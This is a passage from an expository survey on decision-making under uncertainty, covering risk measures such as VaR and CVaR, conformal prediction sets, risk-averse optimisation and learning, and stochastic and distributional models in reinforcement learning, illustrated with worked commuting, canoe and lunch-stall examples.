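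The mean-variance rule adds a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance to the expected cost. With normal travel times (a rough approximation for the main road, since it implies a 2% chance of a negative time), the two roads compare as follows:

| Minutes | Main road | Back road |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 30 | 32 |
| VaR at 95% | 54.7 | 36.9 |
| CVaR at 95% | 60.9 | 38.2 |
| Mean plus 0.05 times the variance | 41.3 | 32.5 |

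All three measures add a penalty to the mean that grows with the spread. If the two roads had the same spread, their penalties would be equal and the main road would still come first. With normal noise, then, a dislike of risk changes the choice only when the spread differs between actions. Here a mild dislike is enough to favor the back road, which has the lower VaR at every level above 57% and the lower CVaR once the average leaves out the best 8% of days.

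The planner of a longer route also needs to know how delays on its stretches are related. Suppose two stretches of road each average 15 minutes with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The mean for the whole trip is 30 minutes whether or not they jam together, but the 95% VaR is about 53 minutes if they jam independently and 63 if they always jam together.

A lump of probability at a single cost can make VaR and CVaR differ widely. A trip on a route through a mountain pass takes 20 minutes on 97 days in 100 and 120 minutes on the three days when snow closes the pass. Its 95% VaR is 20 minutes, the same as for a road that never closes. Its 95% CVaR is 80 minutes, because the worst five days in 100 are the three closures and two ordinary days. *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* (2026) notes that CVaR equals the average of all costs at or above the VaR only if no lump of probability sits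 at the VaR, though many texts describe it that way without this condition. Every trip on this route takes at least 20 minutes, so that average is 23 minutes, the plain mean.

Simeone also interprets CVaR as the highest expected cost under any distribution that multiplies the forecast probability of each outcome by at most $1/(1-\beta)$. At 95% that factor is 20, so the chance of a closure can rise from 3% to 60%, and the expected cost is again $0.6\times120+0.4\times20=80$. Minimising CVaR therefore means minimising the worst expected cost when the forecast may understate the probability of any outcome by up to that factor.

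### Where these rules part from expected utility

Economists usually describe a dislike of risk with a utility function. The equivalent for a cost is a penalty, so the commuter replaces the time $t$ with a penalty $g(t)$ that rises faster and faster as $t$ grows, and takes the road with the lowest average penalty. The average penalty is an expected cost with a nonlinear cost function, so the earlier results apply unchanged.

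The mean-variance rule sometimes gives the same choice as minimizing the average penalty. With $g(t)=e^{\gamma t}$ and normal times, the average penalty is $\exp(\gamma\mu+\gamma^2\sigma^2/2)$, which ranks roads by $\mu+\gamma\sigma^2/2$. For other distributions, the rule can choose a clearly worse road. Suppose one road always takes 30 minutes, and another takes 30 minutes on nine days in ten and 10 minutes on the tenth. The second is never slower, but its occasional fast trip raises its variance. Its mean is 28 and its variance is 36, so with $\lambda=0.1$ it scores 31.6 against 30 and the commuter turns it down.

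VaR resembles an expected cost with a threshold. A commuter who must catch a train in 40 minutes misses it 25% of the time on the main road and 0.4% of the time on the back road, and choosing the road with the lower chance minimises an expected cost. VaR instead fixes the chance of being late at 5% and finds the deadline that matches it, so it does not depend on how long the slowest 5% of trips take.

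CVaR comes closer. For a fixed $t$ in the formula above, it is an expected cost with a kink at $t$, and *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control* (2026) describes the best action as the one with the lowest expected excess over a threshold. But the threshold depends on the situation. Suppose a ferry always takes 30 minutes and a bus takes 20 or 38 with equal chances. The ferry has the lower CVaR over the worst half of cases, 30 against 38. Now add an even chance that the meeting is cancelled and nobody travels. The worst half of cases then consists of all the days with a trip, and the bus has the lower CVaR, 29 against 30. Cancellation doesn't depend on the choice of transport, so it could not reverse the ranking under any penalty function $g$.

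People defend the tail measures for practical reasons. Few organisations can write down a utility function, but many can state a limit they want to stay within 95% of the time, and Wang and colleagues point out that financial regulations often set requirements as percentiles of loss. A limit on VaR restricts how often losses exceed a chosen level, while a limit on CVaR restricts the average loss in the worst cases.

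However, the answer depends on whether the risk measure applies to each day's travel time or to the yearly total. Over 250 working days with independent travel times, the 95% VaR of the total is about 7,890 minutes for the main road and about 8,080 for the back road. A commuter who dislikes risk in the yearly total should take the main road every day, and only one who minds each bad morning separately should take the back road.

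### A set in place of a distribution

A decision-maker who minimises value at risk (VaR) doesn't need a full distribution. A prediction set is enough, meaning a list or range of outcomes that contains the true one with at least a stated probability. Simeone proves that choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss over a well-chosen set gives a VaR as low as the full distribution would allow.

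First, take any action $a$ and any set $C$ that contains the outcome with probability at least $\beta$. Whenever the outcome is in $C$, the cost is at most the worst cost on $C$, so

$$\text{VaR}_\beta(a)\le\max_{y\in C}c(a,y).$$

Second, let $a^*$ be the action with the lowest VaR, $v$, and let $C^*$ be the set of outcomes for which $a^*$ has a loss of at most $v$. By the definition of VaR, $C^*$ contains the outcome with probability at least $\beta$. Someone who sees only $C^*$ and picks the action with the smallest worst-case loss over it faces a worst-case loss of at most $v$, because $a^*$ is available. By the first step, that action's VaR is also at most $v$, the lowest VaR of any action.

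For the commuter, $C^*$ contains every pair of travel times in which the back road takes at most 36.9 minutes. It puts no limit on the main road's time, so the back road has the better worst case. Shifting probability within $C^*$ doesn't affect this choice, but it would change the averages used to minimise expected cost. The forecaster can therefore hand over $C^*$ instead of the full distribution. Building $C^*$ still requires an estimate of the distribution, the cost function and the level $\beta$, so the set is as specific to one user as a tuned single-number forecast.

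Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, established the result for guarantees that hold on average over situations, and tested it on chest X-rays. They scored each action by its benefit to the patient, so higher is better. Part of their scoring table reads:

| Patient's condition | No action | Quarantine | Additional testing |
|---|---|---|---|
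| Normal | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 10 | 8 |

Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of having COVID-19 and an 80% chance of being healthy. Doing nothing has the highest average benefit, 8 compared with 4.8 for testing. But a doctor who wants a benefit that holds with 90% probability must allow for both possibilities. The worst-case benefits of the three actions are then 0, 2 and 4, and testing has the highest. Doing nothing has the highest average benefit until the chance of COVID-19 passes 43%, but a doctor who wants the 90% guarantee would choose it only up to 10%.

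The experiment showed the same pattern. Choosing the action with the highest expected benefit under calibrated probabilities (ones that match observed frequencies) gave the highest average benefit, but it led to no action in over 60% of COVID-19 cases. The risk-averse method, with a 98% guarantee, reduced that share to below 10% and lowered the average benefit by less than 5%. On film recommendations, a 95% guarantee cut the share of bad films that the system recommended by 75% and lowered the average benefit by 15%.

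The 60% is partly a result of the scoring table, which Kiyani and colleagues built with the help of AI. If missing a COVID-19 case scored −90 instead of 0, a doctor who maximises the average score would order tests once the probability of COVID-19 reached about 6%. Some of the apparent need for risk aversion therefore comes from a scoring table that penalises disasters too lightly.

Their method builds its sets by conformal prediction, which uses held-out past cases to determine how large the sets must be to contain the truth at the desired rate. The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the old ones. It also applies to the average over all patients, so the failure rate among those the doctor sends home could be much higher than 2%. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) extends the theory to guarantees that hold separately for each action.

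Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, object that a prediction set doesn't show which of its members are likely, and that preparing for the worst of them may not be what the user needs. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) considers a user who has only a set but cares about expected loss, and looks for the best choice under the worst distribution that fits the set's coverage. Such a user also has to consider outcomes outside the set.

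### Searching for steady settings

Engineers face the two-road problem when they tune a machine whose output is noisier at some settings than at others. They often use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a model to the trials so far and uses it to pick the next one. The usual version looks for the best average result. Griffiths, Aldrick and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness to Aleatoric Uncertainty with Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimisation*, fitted a second model to the noise and penalised noisy settings. This helped on artificial problems and on data about phosphorus in soil. It helped very little on a set of drug-like molecules, where the noise was small compared with the property of interest.

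Makarova, Usmanova and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-averse Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization*, proposed RAHBO, which tests each chosen setting several times to estimate the variance of its results. It then picks the next setting by maximising an optimistic estimate of the mean minus a multiple of the variance. On a test function with three equally high peaks, the standard method returned most often to the noisiest peak, while RAHBO favoured the least noisy. The standard method probably kept going back because it explores uncertain settings, and uncertainty about a noisy setting shrinks slowly.

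They also used real measurements to simulate tuning a Swiss X-ray laser. RAHBO's final settings had much lower variance than the standard method's and only a slightly lower mean. Comparing the mean and variance separately is more informative than comparing scores on the mean-variance objective, which the standard method wasn't designed to optimise.

Noise can also help when only the best sample matters. Griffiths and colleagues mention solar-cell materials as an example, where repeating a recipe may be cheap. If one recipe gives a mean efficiency of 20 with a standard deviation of 1, and another gives a mean of 19 with a standard deviation of 3, the best of ten samples averages 21.5 for the first and 23.6 for the second.

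### Sampling from the bad tail

Wang and colleagues designed Gen-DFL for decision-makers who want a low CVaR. Its forecaster is a normalizing flow, a network that turns random normal numbers into scenarios through reversible steps, so each scenario's probability density can be computed exactly. For each new situation, the system draws scenarios and picks the action with the lowest average cost over the worst share of them. Training combines the usual likelihood loss with the CVaR of the chosen action's extra cost compared with the best action. Because the records hold only one outcome per situation, the method computes this extra cost using a second model, fitted beforehand and then frozen, in place of the true distribution.

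Gen-DFL had the lowest expected regret, measured as a percentage of the best action's expected cost, in 12 of the 14 settings in the main comparison. In the simplest portfolio setting its regret was 3.7%, against 6.9% for the best other method, and in energy scheduling it was 1.1% against 1.5%. Its regret was higher in allocating hospital beds to COVID-19 patients, at 16.9% against 16.4%, with a spread of about four points.

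We can learn little about risk from these figures, because Wang and colleagues computed them with the worst share set to 100%, which makes CVaR the plain mean. In the portfolio task, the uncertain returns enter the objective linearly, so a perfect mean forecast would have had no regret, and Gen-DFL's advantage must come from learning better from limited data. The scores on the two real datasets also depend on a fitted model of the outcomes.

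The evidence on rare bad outcomes is narrower. Versions of Gen-DFL trained on the worst half of outcomes did better in bad cases than versions trained on all outcomes, and the gap widened as the scoring focused on rarer cases. Wang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on Gen-DFL's advantage over point forecasts. The bound grows with the variance and with the focus on rare cases, which they read as showing where Gen-DFL helps most, but an upper bound doesn't guarantee that there is any advantage.

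### One number, trained on the bad cases

Solving a problem over many scenarios for every decision can be slow. Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning*, keep a single forecast per uncertain quantity and an ordinary optimiser, and put the dislike of risk into the training. Their method, RESTRO, multiplies each training example's correction by a weight between 0 and 1:

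$$\lambda_i=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-b\,(\ell_i/\eta-1)\big)}.$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the decision loss of example $i$, $\eta$ is the 90% quantile of the losses in the current batch, and $b$ sets how sharp the cut-off is. With $b=10$, a loss 20% above $\eta$ gets a weight of 0.88 and one 20% below it gets 0.12.

RESTRO minimises the CVaR of hindsight regret, which differs from the CVaR of cost. In an example from the paper, route A always takes 30 minutes, while route B takes 40 minutes on nine days in ten and 5 minutes on the tenth, when a tunnel is open. Route A is better on average and in the worst case. But the worst tenth of its regrets, on days when the tunnel is open, is 25 minutes, compared with 10 for route B. Minimising tail regret therefore leads to route B, which is slower on average. That might suit a dispatcher whom others will judge against the best choice in hindsight, but not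 a commuter who fears long trips.

RESTRO pools all examples because the tail can't be computed within a situation that occurs only once in the data. Mandi and colleagues prove that the pooled CVaR is at least as high as the average of the CVaRs within each situation, so reducing the pooled CVaR lowers the upper limit on that average. But the pooled tail comes mostly from noisy situations. At the ferry terminal, nearly all of the worst tenth of days would be windy.

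They changed some quantities in standard test problems so that average and tail performance would conflict. For instance, some roads cost a tenth of the usual amount 80% of the time and three times the usual amount otherwise. The table gives the average hindsight regret in the worst tenth of test cases, over five repetitions, with the standard deviation in brackets where they reported one. SPO+ is a common training loss that approximates average hindsight regret.

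| Task | Squared error | SPO+ | SPO+ with RESTRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio | 0.43 (0.01) | 0.42 (0.01) | 0.39 (0.01) |
| Shortest path | 5.36 (0.83) | 11.04 (0.96) | 5.07 (0.55) |
| Knapsack (choosing items under a weight limit) | 10.73 (1.50) | 20.54 (5.11) | 8.07 (0.90) |
| Energy scheduling | 242,105 | 238,958 | 227,849 |

On two of the four tasks, training on average regret led to roughly twice the tail regret of a plain mean forecast. RESTRO corrected this, but on the shortest-path task its advantage over the mean forecast is within the spread between repetitions. On the unmodified versions of the first three tasks, it did no better than SPO+.

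Mandi and colleagues didn't compare RESTRO with Gen-DFL or any other method that models the distribution, so we can't tell from their experiment whether modeling it would have reduced tail regret further. A single forecast is enough in principle for choosing a route, but not for an investor who dislikes risk and wants to split the money between assets.

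## What happens when decisions follow one another?

The lunch stall starts each day afresh, whatever its owner made the day before. A canoeist on a river, however, has to start each stroke from wherever the previous stroke and the unpredictable push of the current have left the canoe. Researchers call the situation at each moment the state, the total of all future rewards the return, and a rule that picks an action in every state a policy. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that finds policies from experience.

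When decisions follow one another, two averages are easy to confuse. The mean return is the average total reward that follows an action. It is all a risk-neutral decision-maker needs, because the best action is the one with the highest mean return. The mean next state is the average situation that an action leads to. It is generally not enough for choosing the best action, however accurately a model predicts it.

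The Bellman recursion shows why. Büyüktahtakın (2026), in *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty*, writes it for costs:

$$V_t(s)=\min_a\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,c_t(s,a)+V_{t+1}(S')\,\big].$$

Here $V_t(s)$ is the lowest expected cost from state $s$ at time $t$ until the end, and $S'$ is the random state that follows action $a$. Future costs enter as the average value of the possible next states, $\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(S')]$. A planner who has only the mean next state computes the value at that mean, $V_{t+1}(\mathbb{E}[S'])$. The two are equal if $V_{t+1}$ is a straight line in the state, but they can differ if it has a jump or a bend, as it does with a waterfall, an empty shelf or a missed train.

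### The canoe and the waterfall

A river runs from position 0 to a waterfall at position 5. A canoeist chooses a position, and the current then moves the canoe by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The reward is the final position, or 0 if the canoe goes over the waterfall.

| Chosen position | Where the canoe ends up | Reward at the mean final position | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 1.9 or 3.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
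| 3.9 | 2.9 or 4.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 4.1 | 3.1 or over the edge | 4.1 | 1.55 |
| 4.9 | 3.9 or over the edge | 4.9 | 1.95 |

The current has no effect in a model of the mean, so the plug-in action is a position just under 5. That position is worth about 2, because the canoe goes over half the time. The best position is just under 4, which is worth about 4.

With only one move left, the return is the same as the reward, so the last column lists mean returns. A canoeist who knew those four means and nothing about the current would choose correctly. A planner who assumed a normal push with the right standard deviation of 1 would choose about 3.7 and earn about 3.7. The normal distribution has the wrong shape, but matching the variance is enough to keep the canoe a safe distance from the edge.

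### Predicting the right average

A mean model can still be enough for planning if it predicts the right quantities. Suppose it predicts "the position if the canoe is afloat, and 0 otherwise". The mean of that quantity from 4.9 is 1.95, which is the correct value.

Wan, Abbas and colleagues (2019), in *Planning with Expectation Models*, give the general condition. Describe the next state by a list of features $\phi'$, and suppose its value is a weighted sum $w^\top\phi'$. With reward $r$ and a discount $\gamma$ on later rewards,

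$$\mathbb{E}[\,r+\gamma\,w^\top\phi'\,]=\mathbb{E}[r]+\gamma\,w^\top\mathbb{E}[\phi'],$$

so the mean features do the work of the whole distribution. The features themselves can be any function of the state. For example, if two events each happen half the time but never together, their separate means don't reveal this, but a third feature for "both happened" does.

A mean forecast can also mislead when the planner has more choices to make, even if the value of each choice is linear. Suppose the current carries the canoe to position −1 or +1, on either side of a rock, and the canoeist then steers left or right. Steering towards the side the canoe is on earns 1, and steering the other way loses 1. At position $x$, steering right is worth $x$ and steering left is worth $-x$, so both are worth nothing at the mean position of 0. But the canoeist will see where the canoe is before steering and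 will always earn 1. The better choice is worth $|x|$, which is not linear. *Planning with Expectation Models for Control* (2021) therefore concludes that planners with a mean model and linear values should learn one value per state rather than one per action.

Another solution is to train the model on the values its predictions lead to. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that for planning one step ahead, a model without any randomness can be enough even in a random environment. From 4.9, such a model could predict a final position of 1.95, which has the right value even though the canoe never ends up there. Like the forecast of 138.4 lunches, this prediction is useful only for its purpose. A canoeist who planned several more strokes from 1.95 would be starting from the wrong place. In the paper's experiments,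 models with randomness could still do better, depending on the environment.

*STORI* (2025), a benchmark of random environments, makes the stronger claim that a deterministic model will fail completely in some of them. This is fair for a model that predicts the next state, but the proof by Voelcker and colleagues shows that it does not hold for one-step planning with a model trained on values.

Voelcker and colleagues also found that a popular training loss is biased against randomness. The loss comes from MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans its moves in games with a learned model, and it compares the value of one simulated next state with one recorded result. From 4.9, the recorded rewards are 0 and 3.9, with a variance of 3.8. A model that always predicts 1.95 has an expected loss of 3.8, while a perfect random model has an expected loss of 7.6, because its own random draw adds the same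 variance again. Training therefore makes a random model learn too little randomness. Drawing at least two simulated states and subtracting the variance between their values corrects the bias.

Stochastic MuZero, a version of MuZero for games that involve chance, models chance events separately from the player's moves. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) reports that it averaged about 510,000 points in that game, comparable to other learning methods.

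### Wet-Chicken

The classic test of noise modelling in sequential decisions is a harder version of the canoe problem, which Tresp introduced in 1994 under the name Wet-Chicken. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2016), in *Learning and Policy Search in Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Bayesian Neural Networks*, used a river 5 units wide and 5 long, with the waterfall at the end. At distance $x$ from one bank and $y$ along the river, a stroke $a_y$ between −1 and 1 takes the canoe to

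$$\hat y=y+(a_y-1)+v+s\,\tau,\qquad v=\tfrac{3x}{5},\quad s=3.5-v,$$

where $\tau$ is a random number spread evenly between −1 and 1. At one bank there is no drift but violent turbulence, and at the other a strong drift and little turbulence. A canoe that goes over the edge starts again at the top of the river. The reward at each step is minus the distance to the waterfall.

The noise is heteroscedastic, and near the edge its distribution also has two separate parts. If a canoe is in the middle of the river at $y=4.5$ and its owner does not paddle, then $\hat y=5+2\tau$. Half the time the canoe goes over and returns to 0, and otherwise it lands between 3 and 5. The mean next position is 2, where the canoe cannot land. Depeweg and colleagues call this noise bimodal. It is also mixed-type, since half of the probability is at exactly 0.

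An ordinary network receives the position and the stroke and returns one prediction. Theirs receives an extra random number $z$, drawn afresh each time, and training shapes how the output depends on it. In the example, the network could map every negative $z$ to the top of the river and spread the positive ones between 3 and 5. The weights of the network are also random, which represents epistemic uncertainty. They trained it on 2,500 recorded moves with random strokes, and then looked for a good policy entirely in simulation:

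1. Pick a starting position from the records and draw one set of weights.
2. Let the policy choose a stroke, draw $z$, compute the next position, and repeat for five steps.
3. Average the cost over 20 such runs and adjust the policy to lower it.

The table shows how the policies performed on the true river, averaged over five repetitions, with the standard error in brackets. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that in its basic form predicts a bell curve of constant width, though the version used here could vary the width to some extent.

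| Model used for the simulated runs | Squared error of its predictions | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.289 | −2.71 (0.09) |
| Gaussian process | 1.359 | −3.05 (0.06) |
| Random-input network, older training method | 1.347 | −2.67 (0.10) |
| Random-input network, new training method | 1.347 | −2.37 (0.01) |
| Near-optimal reference, which plans with the true river | | −2.34 |

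The ordinary network made the most accurate predictions, but its policy was clearly worse than that of the best random-input network. Its canoe's average position was 2.29 along the river, or 2.71 from the edge, compared with 2.63 along the river for the best random-input network and 2.66 for the reference.

Depeweg and colleagues added normal noise of constant size to the ordinary network's simulated runs, so it is more like the lunch stall with a fixed buffer than a pure mean model. They didn't test simulated runs without any noise. The gap of 0.34 therefore measures the benefit of getting the noise's shape and varying size right. The Gaussian process did worse than the ordinary network, even though it represented more kinds of uncertainty. The random-input network could represent the noise, but it gained almost nothing under the older training method and improved only when the training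 captured that noise.

On two industrial problems the advantage was smaller or less certain. On a simulated industrial plant, the random-input network scored −174.2, the ordinary network −183.5 and the reference −145.5, so random inputs closed only about a quarter of the gap between the ordinary network and the reference. On a gas turbine model, the random-input network scored −0.41 against −0.65 for the ordinary network, but the ordinary network's standard error was 0.14.

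Part of the difficulty is learning the river's structure from scratch. *Interpretable Dynamics Models for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used a model with separate parts for the turbulence and the chance of falling. This model identified the dynamics from as few as 250 moves, while a standard Gaussian process modelled them too poorly to yield a policy.

### Planning with several models at once

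*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS, the method that made noise modelling common in robot learning. PETS trains five networks on different random resamples of the data, and each network predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. As in the air pollution study, the variances represent noise, and differences between the networks' predictions reflect a lack of data. To judge a sequence of actions, the planner simulates it 20 times, drawing each next state from the distribution predicted by one of the networks, and averages the rewards. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, observes the real result and plans again.

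On a simulated running robot, PETS needed 125 times less data than PPO, a standard method that learns without a model, and 8 times less than another such method. When Chua and colleagues varied the model in PETS, five networks that each predicted a mean and a variance did best, followed by one such network, five networks that predicted only the mean, and one network that predicted only the mean.

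This is weaker evidence for modelling noise than it looks, because the physics simulator behind these tasks is deterministic and left almost no noise to model. Predicting a variance must have helped mainly by improving how the networks learned from few data. The results fit this reading, because how the planner handled uncertainty in its simulated runs made only a minor difference, even though one option was to follow the mean prediction alone. When Chua and colleagues added random errors of up to 20% of the allowed range to the robot's actions, the networks that predicted variances did better and more consistently than those that didn't. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart with errors of 10%, the planner generally also had to carry the uncertainty through its simulated runs to get consistent results.

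Later tests on similar tasks support the same reading. In *Evaluating model-based planning and planner amortization for continuous control* (2021), replacing a deterministic model with a PETS-style ensemble did not change the results significantly on simulated walking robots. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that a deterministic model is enough if the environment is nearly deterministic and the noise has one peak. *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* (2023) attributes the benefit of ensembles to a side effect of their varied simulated data, which keep the learned value function smooth. Smoothing that function directly let a single model outperform an ensemble.

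*FF-JEPA* (2026) compares a deterministic predictor of a robot's intermediate goals with a diffusion model that samples them at random. The random version did best in one environment, a basement. There the deterministic predictor sometimes drove the robot against a wall and then kept repeating the same goal, and a random goal could free it. This apparently explains the advantage, rather than the existence of several good routes. In the other environments, the randomness seemed to do harm.

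A planner can also simulate too much noise. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) shows that PETS-style runs overstate the randomness of the real system, because every switch between networks turns their disagreement into extra noise, which accumulates over the run. In the canoe example, suppose half of the networks predict a current 0.5 too strong and the other half one 0.5 too weak. The simulated canoe then moves by up to 1.5 in one step, so the planner keeps it just under 3.5 and gives up half a point to avoid a danger that doesn't exist.

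Their correction, Infoprop, treats the networks' predictions as noisy readings of one true distribution, combines them into a single estimate, and simulates from that. It uses the disagreement between networks only to decide when to end a simulated run, either because they disagree too much about the current state or because the uncertainty accumulated along the run passes a limit. With this method, a small one-wheeled robot learned to race after 11 minutes of real driving and did substantially better than a conventional controller. That comparison does not isolate the effect of the correction, because the two systems differ in many other ways.

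When several random quantities matter at once, how they depend on each other can matter more than how widely each one varies. Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2026), in *CASSANDRA*, had a planner run a simulated coffee shop for 50 days, setting prices and ordering stock. Their system uses a language model to propose which quantities influence which, and then adjusts the proposals to fit the data. The adjustment turned up a link that the shop's description did not state, which is that customer satisfaction raises the number of customers on the same day. The table gives the average budget at the end:

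| How the model treats the random quantities | Final budget |
|---|---|
| Dependencies from the language model and data | 9,951 |
| All quantities independent | 4,853 |
| Dependencies from data, starting from a random guess | 1,670 |
| Dependencies in a random order | 988 |

Using the wrong dependencies gave worse results than using none. All four models predict distributions, so the experiment does not show how a planner with only mean forecasts would have done.

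### Learning the distribution of the return

Another line of work models the return instead of the next state. Most reinforcement learning methods estimate the mean return of each action. In 2017 Bellemare, Dabney and Munos introduced distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the whole distribution of the return. Their program C51 learned a probability for each of 51 possible returns and did much better on many Atari video games than a similar program that learned only means. Someone who dislikes risk could use this distribution to choose actions. But C51 still chose the action with the highest mean, so it is puzzling that learning the rest of the distribution helped.

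Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in simple settings, learning the whole distribution of returns leads to the same actions as learning only the mean. Suppose a canoeist's estimate of the return from some position is exactly 2, and a new trip from there returns 5. A method that learns means moves its estimate a tenth of the way, to $0.9\times2+0.1\times5=2.3$. A method that learns distributions moves a tenth of its probability from 2 to 5, so its mean is also 2.3. If the two methods start with the same means and see the same trips, their means stay equal after every update, so they always choose the same actions. This still holds if the distribution is limited to a fixed list of totals, provided the method splits the probability of any other total between its neighbours on the list in a way that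 preserves the mean. For example, a total of 2.3 becomes a 70% chance of 2 and a 30% chance of 3.

The proof covers methods that store a separate estimate for every state and action, and some that use a linear function of features. Lyle and colleagues also tested linear functions on two simple control tasks, where the methods that learned distributions learned more slowly and did poorly when they had few features. With neural networks, however, C51 generally learned faster than the method that learned means, although both eventually reached the same level. They conclude that the benefit comes from how training on a distribution affects a neural network.

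Experiments in 2025 and 2026 have tried to measure this. Most compare versions of a critic, the network that estimates the return. In *D2 Actor Critic* (2025), removing the distributional part of the critic clearly lowered performance on three simulated movement tasks. On a single task, making a simulated dog run, *FLAG* (2026) reports a normalised score of 0.680 with a distributional critic and 0.576 with an ordinary one. The experiment had five repetitions, and the confidence intervals overlap.

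Agrawalla, Nauman and Kumar (2026), in *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?*, ran a more controlled test. They studied critics that start from a random number and move it in several small steps to an estimate of the return. Other researchers had explained the success of such critics by their ability to represent the return distribution. Agrawalla and colleagues kept the network and all its settings the same and changed only the training target, which was either the mean return or random draws from the return distribution. The table shows the success rates on four simulated robot tasks:

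| Task | Trained on the mean | Trained on the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Large maze, humanoid robot | 52% | 30% |
| Giant maze, four-legged robot | 86% | 74% |
| Moving two cubes | 72% | 72% |
| Medium maze, humanoid robot | 94% | 94% |

The critics trained on the distribution produced more varied estimates, as expected, but they never led to better decisions. Agrawalla and colleagues attribute the success of these critics to the small steps, which let later steps correct errors in earlier ones and help the network adapt more easily as its targets change during training.

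These results are consistent with the two tests in which a distributional critic helped. Replacing a distributional critic with an ordinary one changes the training loss as well as what the network represents, and the change in loss alone could explain the gain. When Agrawalla and colleagues kept the rest of the training fixed, an agent that chose actions by their mean return did not benefit from learning the distribution.

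## When does modelling the distribution fail to help, or make decisions worse?

A forecaster who goes beyond the mean has more to get wrong. On a windy day at the ferry terminal, demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, a missed customer costs the stall 9, and an unsold lunch costs it 1. Suppose the forecaster knows the mean exactly but reports the wrong standard deviation, and the owner adds 1.28 times the reported figure to the mean:

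| Reported standard deviation | Lunches made | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| None (mean only) | 100 | 119.7 |
| 15 | 119.2 | 66.6 |
| 30 (correct) | 138.4 | 52.6 |
| 60 | 176.9 | 77.4 |
| 90 | 215.3 | 115.3 |
| 120 | 253.8 | 153.8 |

Understating the spread never does worse than ignoring it, because the order then lies between 100 and 138.4, and expected cost falls steadily over that range. Overstating the spread can do worse, but only if the overstatement is large. With a very large buffer the stall almost never runs out, so its cost is about that of the buffer it throws away. This exceeds 119.7, the expected cost of ignoring the spread, when the reported standard deviation is above 93, about 3.1 times the true one.

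How far a forecaster can overstate the spread before the mean becomes the better choice depends on the costs. If a shortage costs 1.5 times as much as a surplus, the limit is slightly more than twofold, though the right buffer saves only 3% compared with the mean. If a shortage costs 99 times as much, the limit is about 17-fold.

Threshold decisions can leave less room for error in the estimated standard deviation. When the forecast is 3 degrees and the true standard deviation is 1, the fruit grower should do nothing, and would do nothing using the mean forecast alone. But if the reported standard deviation is 1.6 or more, the grower pays 30 to avoid an expected loss of 1.35.

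Errors of this size are plausible. The stall's fixed buffer of 25.2 lunches would suit a standard deviation of about 20, which is four times the true figure on calm days. A network that inflates its predicted variance during training can overestimate it by even more.

### Trusting a calibrated forecast

A forecast is calibrated if outcomes follow it: among all the cases that receive the same predictive distribution $q$, outcome $y$ occurs with frequency $q(y)$. A decision-maker who can use only the forecast then loses nothing by treating it as true. Simeone gives a proof and credits the result to Zhao, Kim and colleagues, who published it in 2021. Take all the days on which the forecast $\hat p$ was $q$. The average cost of action $a$ on those days is

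$$\mathbb{E}[c(a,Y)\mid \hat p=q]=\sum_y P(Y=y\mid \hat p=q)\,c(a,y)=\sum_y q(y)\,c(a,y),$$

where calibration justifies the last step. The action that looks cheapest under $q$ is therefore the cheapest single action for that group of days.

The guarantee covers only averages over days with the same forecast, and a forecast can be calibrated without distinguishing between days at all. Suppose one forecaster gives the lunch stall the same distribution every day, a half-and-half mixture of calm and windy demand. This is calibrated. Another forecaster tells calm days from windy ones but always reports half the true standard deviation, which is not calibrated:

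| Forecast | Cost, calm day | Cost, windy day | Average cost | Cost the owner expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mixture every day | 25.2 | 58.7 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| Right kind of day, half the spread | 11.1 | 66.6 | 38.8 | 15.4 |
| Right kind of day, right spread | 8.8 | 52.6 | 30.7 | 30.7 |

The miscalibrated forecast, with its halved spreads, leads to lower costs than the calibrated mixture. But an owner who relies on it expects to pay 15.4 a day and pays 38.8, whereas an owner who relies on the mixture pays on average what it implied. Doubling the halved spreads would fix the miscalibrated forecast, but no such adjustment can help the mixture, because it lacks information about the wind.

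A mean forecast based on better information can also lead to better decisions than a calibrated distribution. Suppose a second stall has the same costs, and half its days bring an average of 70 customers and half an average of 130, with a standard deviation of 5 in each case. If a forecaster knows which kind of day is coming and reports only that day's mean, the owner's average cost is 19.9. If the forecaster can't tell the days apart but reports a calibrated distribution, the owner makes 134 lunches every day, at an average cost of 37.0. Experiments that compare a mean model with a distributional one therefore need to give both the same information.

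Calibration is also hard to check. Simeone notes that a full check requires grouping cases by their entire predictive distribution, which is impractical with more than a few possible outcomes. The most common measure, expected calibration error, uses only the probability of the most likely outcome, and its value depends on how the analyst groups the forecasts.

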